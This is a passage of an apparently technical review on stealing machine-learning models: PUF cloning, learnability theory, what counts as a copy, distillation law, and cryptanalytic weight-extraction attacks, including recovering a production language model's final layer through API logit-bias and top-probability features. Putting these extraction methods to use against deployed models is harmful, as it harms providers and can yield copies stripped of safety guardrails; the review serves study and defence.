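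With the same numbers, the bound for an unspecified method comes to about 160,000 pairs. That is close to the experimental figure, though partly by luck, because the formula omits constants. The bound gives enough pairs for a learner with unlimited time to find a good answer, but the computation could still take very long. Attackers on XOR arbiter PUFs also found that the data and the computation they needed were separate constraints.

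The low-degree algorithm writes the PUF as a weighted combination of parities (a parity records whether an odd number of certain bits are 1) and estimates only the weights of parities over small groups of challenge bits. This works in principle because flipping a few challenge bits rarely changes the response of a threshold function. The guarantee is polynomial for a constant number of components and fails once that number far exceeds the square root of ln *k*. However, the guarantee describes growth and doesn't help with a chip of ordinary size. For a single component and 5 per cent error, the formula calls for groups of up to 928 challenge bits, but a 64-stage PUF has only 64.

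An attacker who can choose the challenges can learn log *k* components in polynomial time, a case where learning fails without that choice. To prove the polynomial-time result, Ganji and colleagues replace each arbiter PUF with a function of only a few challenge bits. XORing about log *k* such functions gives a short formula, and a known algorithm learns short formulas of this type from membership queries. The paper concludes that designs relying on the difficulty of learning about log *k* components are not secure against an attacker who can choose challenges.

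However, the replacement step looks doubtful. A majority vote among many bits is also a threshold function, with equal weights, and no small group of those bits reliably predicts its result. An arbiter PUF's weights are mostly of similar size, so it resembles a majority vote more than a function of a few bits. The conclusion may still be right, since Sayadi and colleagues succeeded with related challenges.

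### The form of the answer

A learner searches within a hypothesis class, the family of functions it is allowed to return. The choice of class can affect how hard a function is to learn. Rivest gives the example of a logical formula with two alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding a formula of this type that fits a set of examples is NP-complete. But every such formula has an equivalent written as a list of either-or conditions, and a learner that may return this second form can learn the function efficiently. Allowing the learner to answer in a different form is called improper learning, and it is more powerful than requiring the original form.

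A class of functions that is too narrow, on the other hand, limits how accurate the model can be. A bistable ring PUF is a loop of stages, configured by the challenge, that settles into one of two stable states. Nobody had a precise formula for it, so some researchers modelled it as a single threshold function, and their accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent however many pairs they added. In 2020 experiments by Ganji and colleagues on 64-stage rings, a threshold function correctly predicted the response to 92.6 per cent of new challenges after training on 1,000 pairs and 93.7 per cent after 10,000.

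They also ran a statistical test that placed the 64-stage rings 50 per cent away from every threshold function. That result contradicts the finding that a threshold function predicts nearly 94 per cent of the responses, so the plateau in accuracy is better evidence that threshold functions are the wrong class. A verifier that tolerates 10 per cent wrong bits would still accept a model with that accuracy.

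*Strong Machine Learning Attack against PUFs with No Mathematical Model* (Ganji, Tajik and colleagues, 2016) had already shown how to learn these ring PUFs without assuming a formula. The method starts from weak learning, which requires only a rule that does slightly better than a coin toss. Boosting then trains a series of such rules, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines them into an accurate predictor. It is guaranteed to reach any accuracy short of perfection, provided that a weak rule exists for every reweighting of the examples. Ganji and colleagues proved that this works for the ring PUFs, and they report that experiments on FPGA circuits supported the theory.

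Weak rules are easy to find if a few challenge bits matter much more than the rest, and the 2016 paper contains a theorem that every PUF has such influential bits. The proof correctly shows that no PUF can be a pure parity, because algorithms learn parities easily and the PUF would be predictable. But this doesn't imply that some bits matter more than others, since a majority vote is not a parity and gives every bit equal weight. Still, engineers had observed influential bits in real circuits.

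An attacker may not need to know the target's formula, so an AI provider can't count on a secret architecture to make its model unlearnable. The attacker still needs a class of functions that contains a good approximation of the model.

### Guarantees for the designer

The guarantee in *Why Attackers Win* holds only while the number of components stays fixed, and noise had limited that number in practice to a few. In reply, *Why Attackers Lose* (Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues, 2017) removed this limit with a majority-vote design. In simulations with 32 components, 51 votes were enough to make four in five challenges at least 95 per cent stable, and about 500 votes made the whole PUF as stable as a single arbiter PUF.

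The proof in that paper covers only stability. For resistance to learning, Wisiol and colleagues rely on how the two best attacks known at the time performed. With voting in place, Becker's reliability method needed a number of pairs that grew exponentially with the number of components, and logistic regression needed exponentially many restarts. They assume a strong attacker who can submit any challenge to the PUF any number of times, but the results cover only those two algorithms. They add that someone with physical access might be able to read the voting counters from memory.

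Fei and colleagues' 2026 calculation of how much known pairs reveal comes closer to a guarantee, because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. They applied it to the configurable tristate PUF, a design nobody had broken, which switches between several types of circuit depending on the challenge. Knowing one pair shifted the odds of the PUF's other responses, and they conclude that the design is insecure. A measurable bias is a flaw by cryptographic standards, but a program that predicts responses slightly better than chance is far from one that can pass for the chip. Boosting closes that gap only if it keeps finding rules that do slightly better than chance on the hard examples.

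The method also measures only what an attacker learns from the first few pairs. It groups simulated PUFs that gave identical responses to all the known challenges, and once more than a few dozen challenges are known, hardly any two of a million simulated circuits will match on all of them. Fei and colleagues found that beyond five XORed components, each further component hardly reduced the bias. Yet the number of pairs that real attacks needed kept rising steeply, from 800,000–2 million for six components to 2.4–20 million for seven.

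### Model extraction as active learning

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) applies the same framework to deployed models. It defines extraction as PAC learning in which the attacker chooses the inputs. The provider holds a function from a family that the attacker knows. The attacker sends a limited number of inputs, receives the outputs, and produces a function of their own. The extraction succeeds if that function's error is below ε, and the attack must succeed with at least a stated probability for every function in the family.

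Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually because labels cost money. In one version, it can make up any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that every algorithm of this type is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries, because an attacker can run the algorithm and get the labels from the API. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it means that results about learning also apply to extraction.

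The number of random examples needed to learn a threshold function with *d* inputs to within error ε grows roughly as *d*/ε, the form of the rule that Rührmair and colleagues fitted to arbiter PUFs. If the learner chooses the examples, the number grows as *d* log(1/ε), under some assumptions about the data. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many random examples, but only a fixed number of additional chosen ones.

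Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries to extract a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The copy's weights were within a distance of 0.0001 of the original's, and the queries would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. This classifier is the same kind of function as a 64-stage arbiter PUF, so condition (b) holds for deployed models of this type for the same reason it holds for the PUF.

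Because of this equivalence, extracting a model is only as easy as learning it with queries, so complicated models can still be hard to copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that active learning theory mostly assumes the learner already knows the right hypothesis class, and that for some families of functions, choosing the inputs brings no advantage over random examples. They also left deep neural networks as an open problem, because active learning algorithms narrow down the set of functions that fit the answers so far, and it was hard to analyse how one query narrows that set for a deep network.

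### What theorists have proved about neural networks

Most theorems about learning neural networks concern ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A hidden layer is a row of such units between the input and the output. In the usual setting, the learner receives exact outputs for inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and must find a function with a small average squared error.

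| Network | What the learner sees | Polynomial-time learning | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights | Random examples | Possible | None |
| One hidden layer, any weights | Outputs for chosen inputs | Possible | None |
| Two hidden layers | Approximate averages only | Impossible | None |
| Two hidden layers | Random examples | Impossible | Learning with Rounding is hard |
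| A larger fixed number of layers | Outputs for chosen inputs | Impossible | Decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors is hard |

"Impossible" means that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network of that kind if the assumption holds. The three negative results come from *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022). The assumptions are that certain problems used in cryptography have no efficient solution. Decisional Diffie–Hellman concerns powers in certain number systems, while Learning with Errors and Learning with Rounding involve solving linear equations whose results are slightly wrong or rounded, respectively.

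Each proof uses a network built around a function that is hard to learn. The early part of the network turns each Gaussian input into a bit according to its sign, and the rest computes the function from those bits. An extra piece pushes the output to zero wherever an input is too close to zero to give a clear bit. Anyone who could learn such a network could also learn the function inside it.

The theorem about approximate averages covers learners that use only estimates of averages over all inputs, never individual examples. Nearly all known methods with proven guarantees work this way, including noisy gradient descent, a variant of the standard way to train networks. The hidden function in this theorem is a parity, which is hard to learn from averages but so easy to learn from individual examples that Ganji and colleagues ruled parities out as PUFs. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a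 separate proof for random examples, with a hidden function taken from cryptography.

Chen and colleagues' theorem about chosen inputs is the most relevant to APIs, because it covers learners who can request the output for any input. It applies to networks above some fixed number of layers. An algorithm from 2021 learns any network with one hidden layer from chosen inputs, and Chen and colleagues left open at what depth in between learning becomes hard.

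In 2022 it was unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn sums of ReLUs with positive weights from random Gaussian examples. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, also gives one, for networks without constant terms, and does not assume that the hidden units differ clearly from one another. The learner may return a network with up to twice as many hidden units as the original, another case where learning is easier if the answer can differ in form. Neither paper affects the theorems about two or more hidden layers.

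These theorems do not settle whether condition (b) holds for large models. The hardness results concern the worst cases in a family of networks, those built to contain a cryptographic function, and no one has shown that training on ordinary data produces similar networks. Experiments have even recovered the weights of some trained networks. The positive results cover only networks that have one hidden layer or are small relative to their input, whereas language models have many layers, a more complex architecture than plain ReLU networks, and text as input.

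### Counting bits

Even when a family of functions is learnable, the learner needs enough information to tell its members apart. Claude Shannon applied this idea to ciphers. Rivest describes Shannon's "unicity distance" as the amount of intercepted text after which only one key should fit. It equals the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy of each letter.

A similar calculation gives a lower bound for deployed models. If a model has 10<sup>12</sup> weights of 8 bits each, its weights contain 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. If it answers in tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token conveys at most about 17 bits. Recovering the weights exactly from text alone would therefore take at least about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> output tokens, whatever inputs the attacker chooses. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, that would cost about five million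 dollars.

The true requirement could be higher, because ordinary text is fairly predictable, so most tokens carry far fewer than 17 bits, and no known method comes near the floor. It could also be lower, because trained weights may be compressible, and an API that returns probabilities along with its text provides more information per answer. Some of the information in the weights also never reaches the output, because reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged.

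A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 65 weights, or 520 bits at 8 bits each. Each response supplies at most one bit, so by the same reasoning, copying the PUF takes at least 520 responses. Rührmair and colleagues needed 640 pairs to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Copying the assumed language model requires about a billion times as many answers, each a token instead of a single bit.

This minimum applies only to recovering the weights exactly. Someone who wants a model that behaves similarly, or does one job equally well, may need far fewer answers because many different sets of weights would work.

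## What counts as a copy

Condition (c) of the argument is that a good approximation is enough. For a PUF, a bank's protocol sets how good the approximation must be. But people use "copy of a deployed model" in several senses, and a model can be a copy in one sense without being a copy in another.

### The standard for a PUF clone

Rührmair and colleagues call an attack on a real chip successful if the program's prediction rate is higher than the PUF's stability over the changes in temperature, voltage and age expected during its use. The verifier has to allow for a genuine chip's errors, so a program that makes no more errors than the chip also passes. A 64-stage arbiter PUF is about 95 per cent stable, so a program that is right 95 per cent of the time can pass as the device.

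Asking for longer responses doesn't help the bank. Suppose it requires 64 bits, each 95 per cent stable, with independent errors. The genuine chip gets all 64 right only about 4 per cent of the time, and so does the program, so requiring a perfect match would usually reject both. Protocols that turn the responses into a secret key first correct the chip's errors, and the same correction would fix the program's errors if it makes no more than the chip does.

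The standard is vaguer for a design that nobody has built, because its stability can't be measured. For these designs, Rührmair and colleagues ask that the prediction rate clearly exceed the stability of existing circuits.

A single percentage is enough here because each response bit is either right or wrong, and no wrong bit does more damage than another. The bank picks its challenges at random, so only the average accuracy matters.

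### Four meanings of "copy"

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank the possible aims of model extraction by strictness. They set aside identical weights as an aim, since many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant term and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing that a user could observe. That leaves three aims. With *O* for the original and *Ô* for the copy, they are:

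- Functional equivalence: *Ô*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) for every possible input *x*.
- Fidelity: the copy maximises Pr[*S*(*Ô*(*x*), *O*(*x*))], the probability that the two outputs count as similar, for inputs *x* drawn from some chosen distribution. *S* is a chosen test of similarity. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, Jagielski and colleagues use agreement on the label.
- Task accuracy: the copy maximises Pr[*Ô*(*x*) = *y*], the probability of giving the correct answer *y*, for questions and answers drawn from the task. The aim is to match or exceed the original's accuracy.

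Fidelity and task accuracy conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. If the original is right on 90 per cent of questions, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats every error and is also right on 90 per cent, while a model that is always right agrees with the original on only 90 per cent of questions.

Functional equivalence is far stricter than high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which can be as small as one in 10<sup>24</sup> for a network with 30 units and inputs that take 256 values each. A copy that always outputs zero would agree with such a network on practically every random input without being equivalent to it. Checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with the weights of both.

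A thief who wants a working model without paying to develop it needs only task accuracy. Someone who studies the copy to prepare a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original, needs fidelity, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the original shares it.

For a PUF, fidelity and accuracy are the same, since the correct response is by definition whatever the chip returns. Rührmair and colleagues measured fidelity over uniformly random challenges, which they reported as the prediction rate.

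The fourth meaning is acquiring a capability without resembling the source. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes an adversary who can succeed without replicating a model, by recovering much of its useful performance at lower cost or under weaker governance. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define capability for agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent's capability is the share of tasks in some family that it can be expected to complete, with a separate check for each task. The attacker aims to narrow the gap between the original's share and that of their own weaker agent.

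In the opening comparison, the stronger agent completed 80 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one 31 per cent, though both had the same written procedures. If the weaker agent reached 70 per cent, it would have closed about four-fifths of the gap, whether or not it worked the same way as the stronger one.

Acquired capability compares the attacker's model with what it could do before, rather than with the original, as task accuracy does. It also requires that the improvement came from the original, which two sets of test scores can't establish.

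Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) knew of no formal definition of success for extraction aimed at accuracy, and proposed one based on cost in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. The copy must match the original's accuracy and cost less than developing the model would have. In their example, labelling a standard set of 60,000 small images costs about 2,400 dollars. An attack that needs 20 million queries is then worthwhile only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents, while one that needs 3,000 queries breaks even at 80 cents each. By this standard, whether the same copy counts as a success could change with prices.

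### Why a language model has no 95 per cent

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a different reply each time. "The same output" therefore has to mean the same probabilities over all possible replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether samples from a reference model and from an API come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which checks whether a reply from the API looks like a random draw from the reference model.

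Such tests suit an auditor who wants to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They don't establish how much a copy may differ from the original, because with enough samples a good test will detect even differences no user would notice.

By the PUF standard, a model would count as a copy if its replies differed from the original's no more than the original's replies differ from each other. But the original's replies may differ mostly in wording, while the copy's may differ from them in whether they are right. The bank must also tolerate noise because its own cards are noisy. Nobody has to make that allowance for a language model, and how much error is acceptable depends on what the copy's owner wants to do with it.

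Any fidelity figure also depends on the choice of inputs, and a different choice can give a different figure for the same two models. A bank can draw its challenges uniformly because every 64-bit string is a valid challenge. But most random strings of text are not questions anybody would ask, so somebody has to decide which questions count. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.01 per cent chance of resembling the intended data for a model that judges how pairs of sentences relate, and a 0.00001 per cent chance for a classifier of small images.

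An average agreement rate can also miss differences on the inputs that matter most. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the copy handles all of those differently from the original but everything else identically. The two models agree 99.9 per cent of the time, but never on a dangerous request. Small changes to an input can expose differences too. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes student and teacher image classifiers that agree on a picture but disagree after it is altered slightly.

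### Hard cases

Whether a copy is considered theft depends partly on how its developer made it. A U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that forbid such use. The definition doesn't require the new model to resemble the original, and it excludes training that complies with the owner's terms. Investigators may infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

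The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session in April 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill in principle but objects that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service.

A student model can match its teacher's benchmark score while making different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that each get half the questions right may fail on entirely different ones. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that students' performance on reasoning tests was mostly only weakly related to how often they agreed with their teacher, and that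 on one set of arithmetic problems the relation was clearly negative.

Such a student meets the standard of task accuracy but has only moderate fidelity. If the developer had trained it on the provider's outputs in violation of the terms, the provider would call it theft, since customers could switch to it. The bill would also treat it as theft. Someone who saw only the two models' answers might have no reason to suspect copying.

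Shared mistakes, on the other hand, don't prove copying. Two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate are both right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, and both wrong on another 1 per cent. Goel and colleagues build on a measure that subtracts this expected overlap:

*k* = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, *k* would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By that measure, different companies' models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

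In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

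Two PUFs of the same design disagree on about half of their responses, so a program that agrees with one of them 95 per cent of the time must have learned from it. Language models learn from overlapping data about the same world, so a high rate of agreement between two of them is much weaker evidence that one is a copy of the other.

A student model may also copy its teacher's style without its skill. It will then have high fidelity on a test that compares wording but not on one that compares final answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, measured accuracy and similarity of text for six ways of training a small model on a large one's replies, with 1,000 queries each. Two of the resulting models had nearly the same average accuracy, 61.05 and 61.12 per cent, but their text scored 0.073 and 0.338 for similarity to the large model's.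 The most similar of the six, at 0.349, was less accurate than either, at 59.1 per cent. These differences in accuracy are small, so the experiment shows that style and skill can vary separately, but it isn't an extreme case.

The provider might still object to an imitation only of style, particularly if customers mistook it for the original. The bill's definition fits this case less well, since it concerns the extraction of capabilities and there may have been little to extract. An impostor needs a PUF clone only to pass for the original, but the student's developer has gained the least of anyone in these cases, because a chatbot that merely sounds like a better one still gives worse answers.

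A third student has high fidelity to its teacher on everyday requests but low fidelity on harmful ones, where its refusals differ. It may fully match the teacher's task accuracy, but it is not functionally equivalent. Standard evaluations could miss the difference because, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), they check whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities, not whether safety properties transfer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that small flaws in a teacher's safety became notable failures in students trained on its responses.

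The provider would call this theft, and governments have a further reason to object. The Center for Data Innovation warns that distilled models may inherit a leading system's capabilities without its guardrails. For governments, the missing guardrails make the copy worse than the original, though a user who dislikes refusals might prefer it. The copy would count as a good clone under a standard based on average agreement, like the one for PUFs.

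The last student surpasses its teacher, which Jagielski and colleagues allow for in their definition of task accuracy. But the better the student becomes, the lower its fidelity must fall. If the teacher is right on 80 per cent of questions and the student on 95 per cent, they can agree on at most 85 per cent. Goel and colleagues studied a strong model that learns from a weaker model's answers and ends up ahead of it. The strong model gained more when the two differed more to begin with, so some of the final ability must come from the student.

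Such a student meets the standards of task accuracy and, if the teacher's answers helped, acquired capability. The provider could call this theft, and the bill covers it because its terms include querying a model to "improve" another. The student's developer could reply that it can't have stolen an ability the teacher never had. Both may be right, since the teacher's answers can be a valuable input to a model that is better than the teacher. A program can't surpass a PUF in this way, because the chip's usual response is the only correct one, even if the program gives it more steadily than the chip when the voltage changes.

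### The kind of copying that PUFs are a precedent for

The attacks on PUFs achieved fidelity, meaning high agreement with one particular chip on randomly chosen inputs. They did not need functional equivalence, and even the same noisy chip doesn't always give the same output for the same input. The precedent therefore applies most directly when somebody wants to match one specific deployed model, including its mistakes. A close example is an attacker who copies a company's image classifier to find pictures that fool it, because the classifier picks from a fixed list of labels and only its own errors are useful to the attacker. Even there, no protocol sets the required rate of agreement, which depends on how many of the pictures that fool the copy also fool the original.

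Work on cloning PUFs provides no evidence about copying task accuracy or acquired capability, because a chip has no task that another chip could do equally well in a different way. These two kinds of copying matter most to a company selling a language model. Condition (c) is easier to meet for them than for fidelity, since a copy can be useful even if its mistakes and wording differ from the original's.

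## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

Attackers cloned arbiter PUFs by estimating the delays hidden in the chip. The closest counterpart for deployed models is recovering some or all of the weights from pairs of queries and answers. Mathematicians and cryptographers have studied that problem since the early 1990s, but the best-known early attacks on commercial services date from 2016. At the time, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML let customers upload data and train a model on it, and some let the model's owner charge other people for predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's services that they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's.

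### A weighted sum and its sign

Some of the simplest models on offer answered yes-or-no questions by logistic regression, the method that PUF attackers used. With *d* inputs, a weight for each, a constant β and the S-shaped curve σ, the probability of a yes is

*p* = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>* + β)

The model answers yes if the weighted sum is positive and no if it is negative, just as an arbiter PUF's response depends on the sign of a weighted sum. If a service returned only yes or no, an attacker would face much the same problem as with the PUF.

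In 2016, the services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML also returned a confidence score, which for logistic regression is *p* itself to many decimal places. Inverting the S-shaped curve recovers the sum from *p*. Each query pair then gives a linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknown weights, so *d* + 1 pairs are enough to solve for all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a model of this type, and 113 for the largest. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depended only on the number of weights, so a model trained on a million records took no more queries to copy than one of the same size trained on a thousand. This is a problem for a service that recovers its training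 costs through fees.

The same arithmetic applies to the chip. If the arbiter reported the gap *D* instead of its sign, an attacker could, noise aside, solve for the 65 weights of a 64-stage PUF from 65 pairs. Rührmair and colleagues had only the signs, and needed 640 pairs for 95 per cent accuracy. By their rule of thumb, an error rate of one in a million would take more than 30 million pairs. A confidence score also reveals the overall scale of the weights, which signs never do.

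Other kinds of model took more work to copy. Copying a ten-category classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying two of BigML's decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple tests, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. These copies all matched the originals on every tested input. For small neural networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99.9 per cent agreement with 5,410 queries on average, and complete agreement on the tested inputs with 54,100.

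A provider could respond by returning labels without scores. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several types of model from labels alone with more than 99 per cent agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. One would expect this from the PUF results, where attackers succeeded with only a single bit per answer.

### Networks made of straight pieces

A neural network nests many weighted sums inside one another, so its output no longer gives a simple linear equation. But a network of ReLU units is still made of linear pieces. As long as an input changes too little to switch any unit on or off, the whole network acts as a single weighted sum. When a unit switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on the weights into and out of that unit. Each unit therefore has its own effect on the output, much as each component of an XOR arbiter PUF had its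 own effect on Becker's reliability data.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these bends to recover a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for any permitted input. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries, with a worst-case difference of 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Both copies are nearly functionally equivalent to the originals.

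The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any input, and receives the complete numerical output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that the network uses ReLU units. Carlini and colleagues thought that later work could relax every assumption except the use of ReLU units.

Some researchers, like Rivest in 1991, treat recovering a function from its answers as codebreaking. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attacks using chosen inputs, so it would be surprising if neural networks, which nobody designs for that purpose, withstood them too. This is a good reason to test a network's resistance before relying on it. It does not show that every network can be broken with feasible effort, and the hardness theorems for deeper networks suggest that some cannot.

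The 2020 method found each unit's weights only up to a common factor, whose sign it could not determine. The sign matters because a ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is possible for a few tens of units but not for 256, where there are 2<sup>256</sup> combinations.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to determine the signs in polynomial time. The researchers applied it to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units each, and 1,249,802 parameters. Their most general technique needs about 600 queries per unit, plus some checks to deal with limited numerical precision. It got 2,038 of the 2,048 signs right, and it had marked all ten wrong ones as doubtful.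 The researchers estimate that the whole job would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

That experiment recovered the signs but not the rest of the weights, so it was not a full extraction of a network with more than a million parameters, as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out. The paper also finds that once the signs can be recovered quickly, most of the time is spent recovering the weights up to sign. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) then showed that the existing method for that part, which several papers had adopted from the 2020 work, failed beyond the third hidden layer. It improved both parts and achieved the first polynomial end-to-end extraction of networks of significant depth. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic remained the main limit.

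### Labels alone

The attacks on ReLU networks described so far use the network's numerical output. An interface that returns only the predicted category is much closer to a PUF's.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first functionally equivalent extraction of ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had up to 100,000 parameters, and the attack ran within several hours on one processor core. However, the number of queries doubles with each unit added to the network. A network with few units can still have many parameters, since ten units that each read 10,000 inputs have 100,000 weights in total.

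*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) proposed a method that runs in polynomial rather than exponential time. It also works by finding the points where the network's linear behaviour changes. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questioned whether the running time is polynomial. Later work includes *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

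Some interfaces return scores for only the few most likely categories. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the attacks to a close relative of the ReLU, finds that the effort stays polynomial in this case and depends little on how many scores are returned.

### One block of a transformer

Language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which resembles a small network with one hidden layer. Normalisation steps keep the numbers in a steady range, and shortcuts carry each part's input around it. Production models mostly use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so their output has no abrupt bends, which would have stopped the attack of Carlini and colleagues in 2020.

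Several papers overcame this obstacle for parts of a transformer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how an attacker could recover attention weights in a simplified setting, and reports no immediate implications for real systems. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers an isolated feed-forward block with smooth activations. Outside language models, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, without assuming that the attacker knows the architecture.

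In the newest result, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered complete blocks, including attention, normalisation and shortcuts, with up to 1,049,088 parameters. At the largest size they needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. Less than one query per parameter can be enough because each answer contains 256 numbers.

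They also ran the target in four number formats. When it used 64-bit arithmetic, the copy's output on new inputs was off by at most about two parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. In the coarser of the two 16-bit formats, which lose much more to rounding, the error was at most 0.8 per cent. This weakens an objection raised a few weeks earlier. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper about reading weights from a chip's power consumption, had argued that polynomial-time extraction depends on high-precision arithmetic and on small or simple ReLU networks.

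Zheng and colleagues worked under conditions that no customer of a language model has. Their blocks had synthetic weights, and the attacker knew the architecture, could feed any list of numbers straight into the block, and could read its whole output vector. In a real model, earlier blocks produce a block's input, and later blocks transform its output before a user sees anything. They also left out positional encoding, the information about word order that language models normally add. They cite a method from November 2026 that handles several blocks at once and allows for positional encoding, but its experiments covered only small synthetic models, used 128-bit arithmetic, and required the output at every position in the text.

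### The last layer of a production model

In 2024, researchers recovered weights from commercial language models, starting with the last layer. This layer turns a list of internal numbers, usually a few thousand, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 50,000 or 100,000 tokens. Each score is a weighted sum of the same internal numbers, so however many prompts a user tries, the lists of scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. With enough complete lists, the user can work out how many internal numbers there are (the model's width) and, up to an ambiguity, the layer's weights.

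No provider returned complete lists. But OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and also accepted a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the scores of tokens the user selects. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the two features together were enough to reconstruct the lists. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models:

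| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

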